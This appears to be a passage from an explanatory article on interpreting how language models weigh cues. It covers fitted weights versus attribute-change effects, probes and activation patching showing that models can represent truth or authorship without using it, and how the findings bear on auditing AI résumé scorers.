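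Some choices would probably have changed even if nothing had been removed. In the wider experiment, two answers to the same problem differed about 27% of the time when the researchers sampled again, changed the order of the attributes or swapped the options. The removal test kept the order fixed, so fewer of its choices may have changed by chance, although closely matched options could have raised that number. The stated reason may therefore have had less influence than the 36.0% suggests. The gap between 59.2% and 36.0% is more informative, because random changes affect both figures.

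Freedman and Toni also compared the fitted weights with the effects of changing each attribute to medium, one at a time. The table gives each attribute's share of the total in two of the settings.

| Attribute | Share of fitted weights | Share of effects on choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, policies** | | |
| Effectiveness | 39.9% | 44.6% |
| Compliance | 22.3% | 19.2% |
| Safety | 21.6% | 20.1% |
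| Ease of implementation | 16.2% | 16.1% |
| **Ministral, software** | | |
| Reliability | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Capability | 28.2% | 30.4% |
| Maintainability | 19.5% | 18.9% |
| Ease of adoption | 13.9% | 13.4% |

The shares are close, and only compliance and safety, which had nearly equal weights, swap ranks. This is good evidence that the weights predict how choices respond to changes in the profiles. It is weaker evidence about the process inside the model, because "medium" was already one of the levels used to fit the equations. Any procedure that produces the same choices would pass the test, even one that doesn't add up weighted attributes. All of these tests also use invented profiles, which a scorer may treat differently from real ones.

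### What the model represents and what reaches the answer

A weight may be small for at least two reasons. The scorer may fail to detect the attribute, or it may detect it but give it little influence. Suppose one scorer fails to detect a missing skill in half of the profiles and deducts 4 points in the rest, while another always detects it and deducts 2. Both have a coefficient of −2, but the first needs clearer profiles, and the second needs different instructions if 2 points is too little.

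*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) adds a second lens to Brunswik's lens model to separate two stages of a language model's judgement. In the first stage, the model turns the cues in a text into internal states, long lists of numbers that it computes for each position in the prompt. In the second, it turns those states into an answer. Laubrock studied the first stage with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from the internal states.

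The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters and published weights, so their internal states could be inspected. One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions that had also gone through post-training, which turns them into assistants. The table shows how well the probes and the models' answers separated true statements from false ones. A score of 0 means no separation, a negative score means that false statements tended to score as truer than true ones, and the maximum is 4.54.

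| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes could identify whether the statements were true in every base model, but four of the six models used this information poorly or not at all in their answers. The two Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False", so their scores are less certain. A further probe suggests that OLMo 2 and Apertus may have responded to whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the word "not", but Laubrock didn't check this for individual statements. A regression on such a model's answers would give the negation almost no weight, even though the model's internal states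 contained information about whether the statements were true.

A probe shows only that a property can be extracted from a model's internal states, not that the model uses it. Laubrock therefore also copied internal states from the trained version of each model into the base version. Copying the middle-layer states at the positions after the statement was enough to repair the base models' answers. On a subset of the statements, OLMo 2's score rose from 0.63 to 3.26 and Apertus's from −0.87 to 4.15, the maximum for that subset.

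Copying the states of the statement itself transferred 82% of the improvement in OLMo 2 at layer 12, but never more than 23% in Apertus at any layer. Training had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represented a negated statement, while in Apertus it had mainly changed how later parts of the prompt used the statement. A regression on the answers would show a larger weight for negation in both models, so it could not reveal this difference.

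The other main task was to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. For short chat messages, Laubrock fitted equations to the models' answers using 34 properties of the text, such as word length. For four of the trained models, the predictions of these equations correlated negatively (−0.49 to −0.61) with the predictions of an equation fitted to the true authorship. The models were more likely to label messages as AI if they had long words and a formal style, although the AI messages in this collection were less formal than the human ones. Yet probes separated the human and AI messages fairly well. The fitted weights therefore described which properties the answers depended on, but didn't capture all the information the models had extracted from the messages.

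A little training can change this second stage considerably. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. The labelled examples raised the score on local newspaper articles from −0.06 to 2.18, but lowered it on chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58. The results from probes of the text itself hardly changed. The model learned to rely on differences between human and AI news, some of which are reversed in chats. So a new version of a scorer may have very different fitted weights even if it extracts the same information from a résumé.

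#### Recognising a cue without using it

Companies rarely publish the internal states of their largest models, but anyone can test separately whether a model recognises a cue and whether the cue affects its decisions. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, along with how often each source had been right before. They asked each model to name the more reliable source and, in a separate request, to choose which report to believe. They then swapped the two track records and measured how much the choices changed.

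| Model | Named the more reliable source | Effect of the swap on choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All six models recognised the reliable source almost every time, but its influence on their choices ranged from none to complete. A model may give the cue some weight even when the measured effect is zero, because if another cue already strongly favours one report, a change in reliability may alter the model's preference without changing its choice. GPT-5.4, for instance, responded much more to whether reports rested on independent evidence, which changed its choices by 70.2 points. Graded scores or answer probabilities would show smaller effects.

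The influence of a cue also depended on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave models a structured list of the facts, either alone or with a principle for weighing the evidence. The principle added no new information about the case, but it raised the effect of reliability by 39.2 and 47.2 percentage points in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters showed no comparable change.

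The same two questions would help interpret a hiring scorer's weights. In the résumé audit described earlier, MiniMax failed to detect most of the missing qualifications, which may explain many of its small penalties. DeepSeek detected most of them but did not always lower its score. An employer using MiniMax could try listing qualifications more clearly in the résumés. With DeepSeek, it would make more sense to change the instructions or apply the requirement outside the model.
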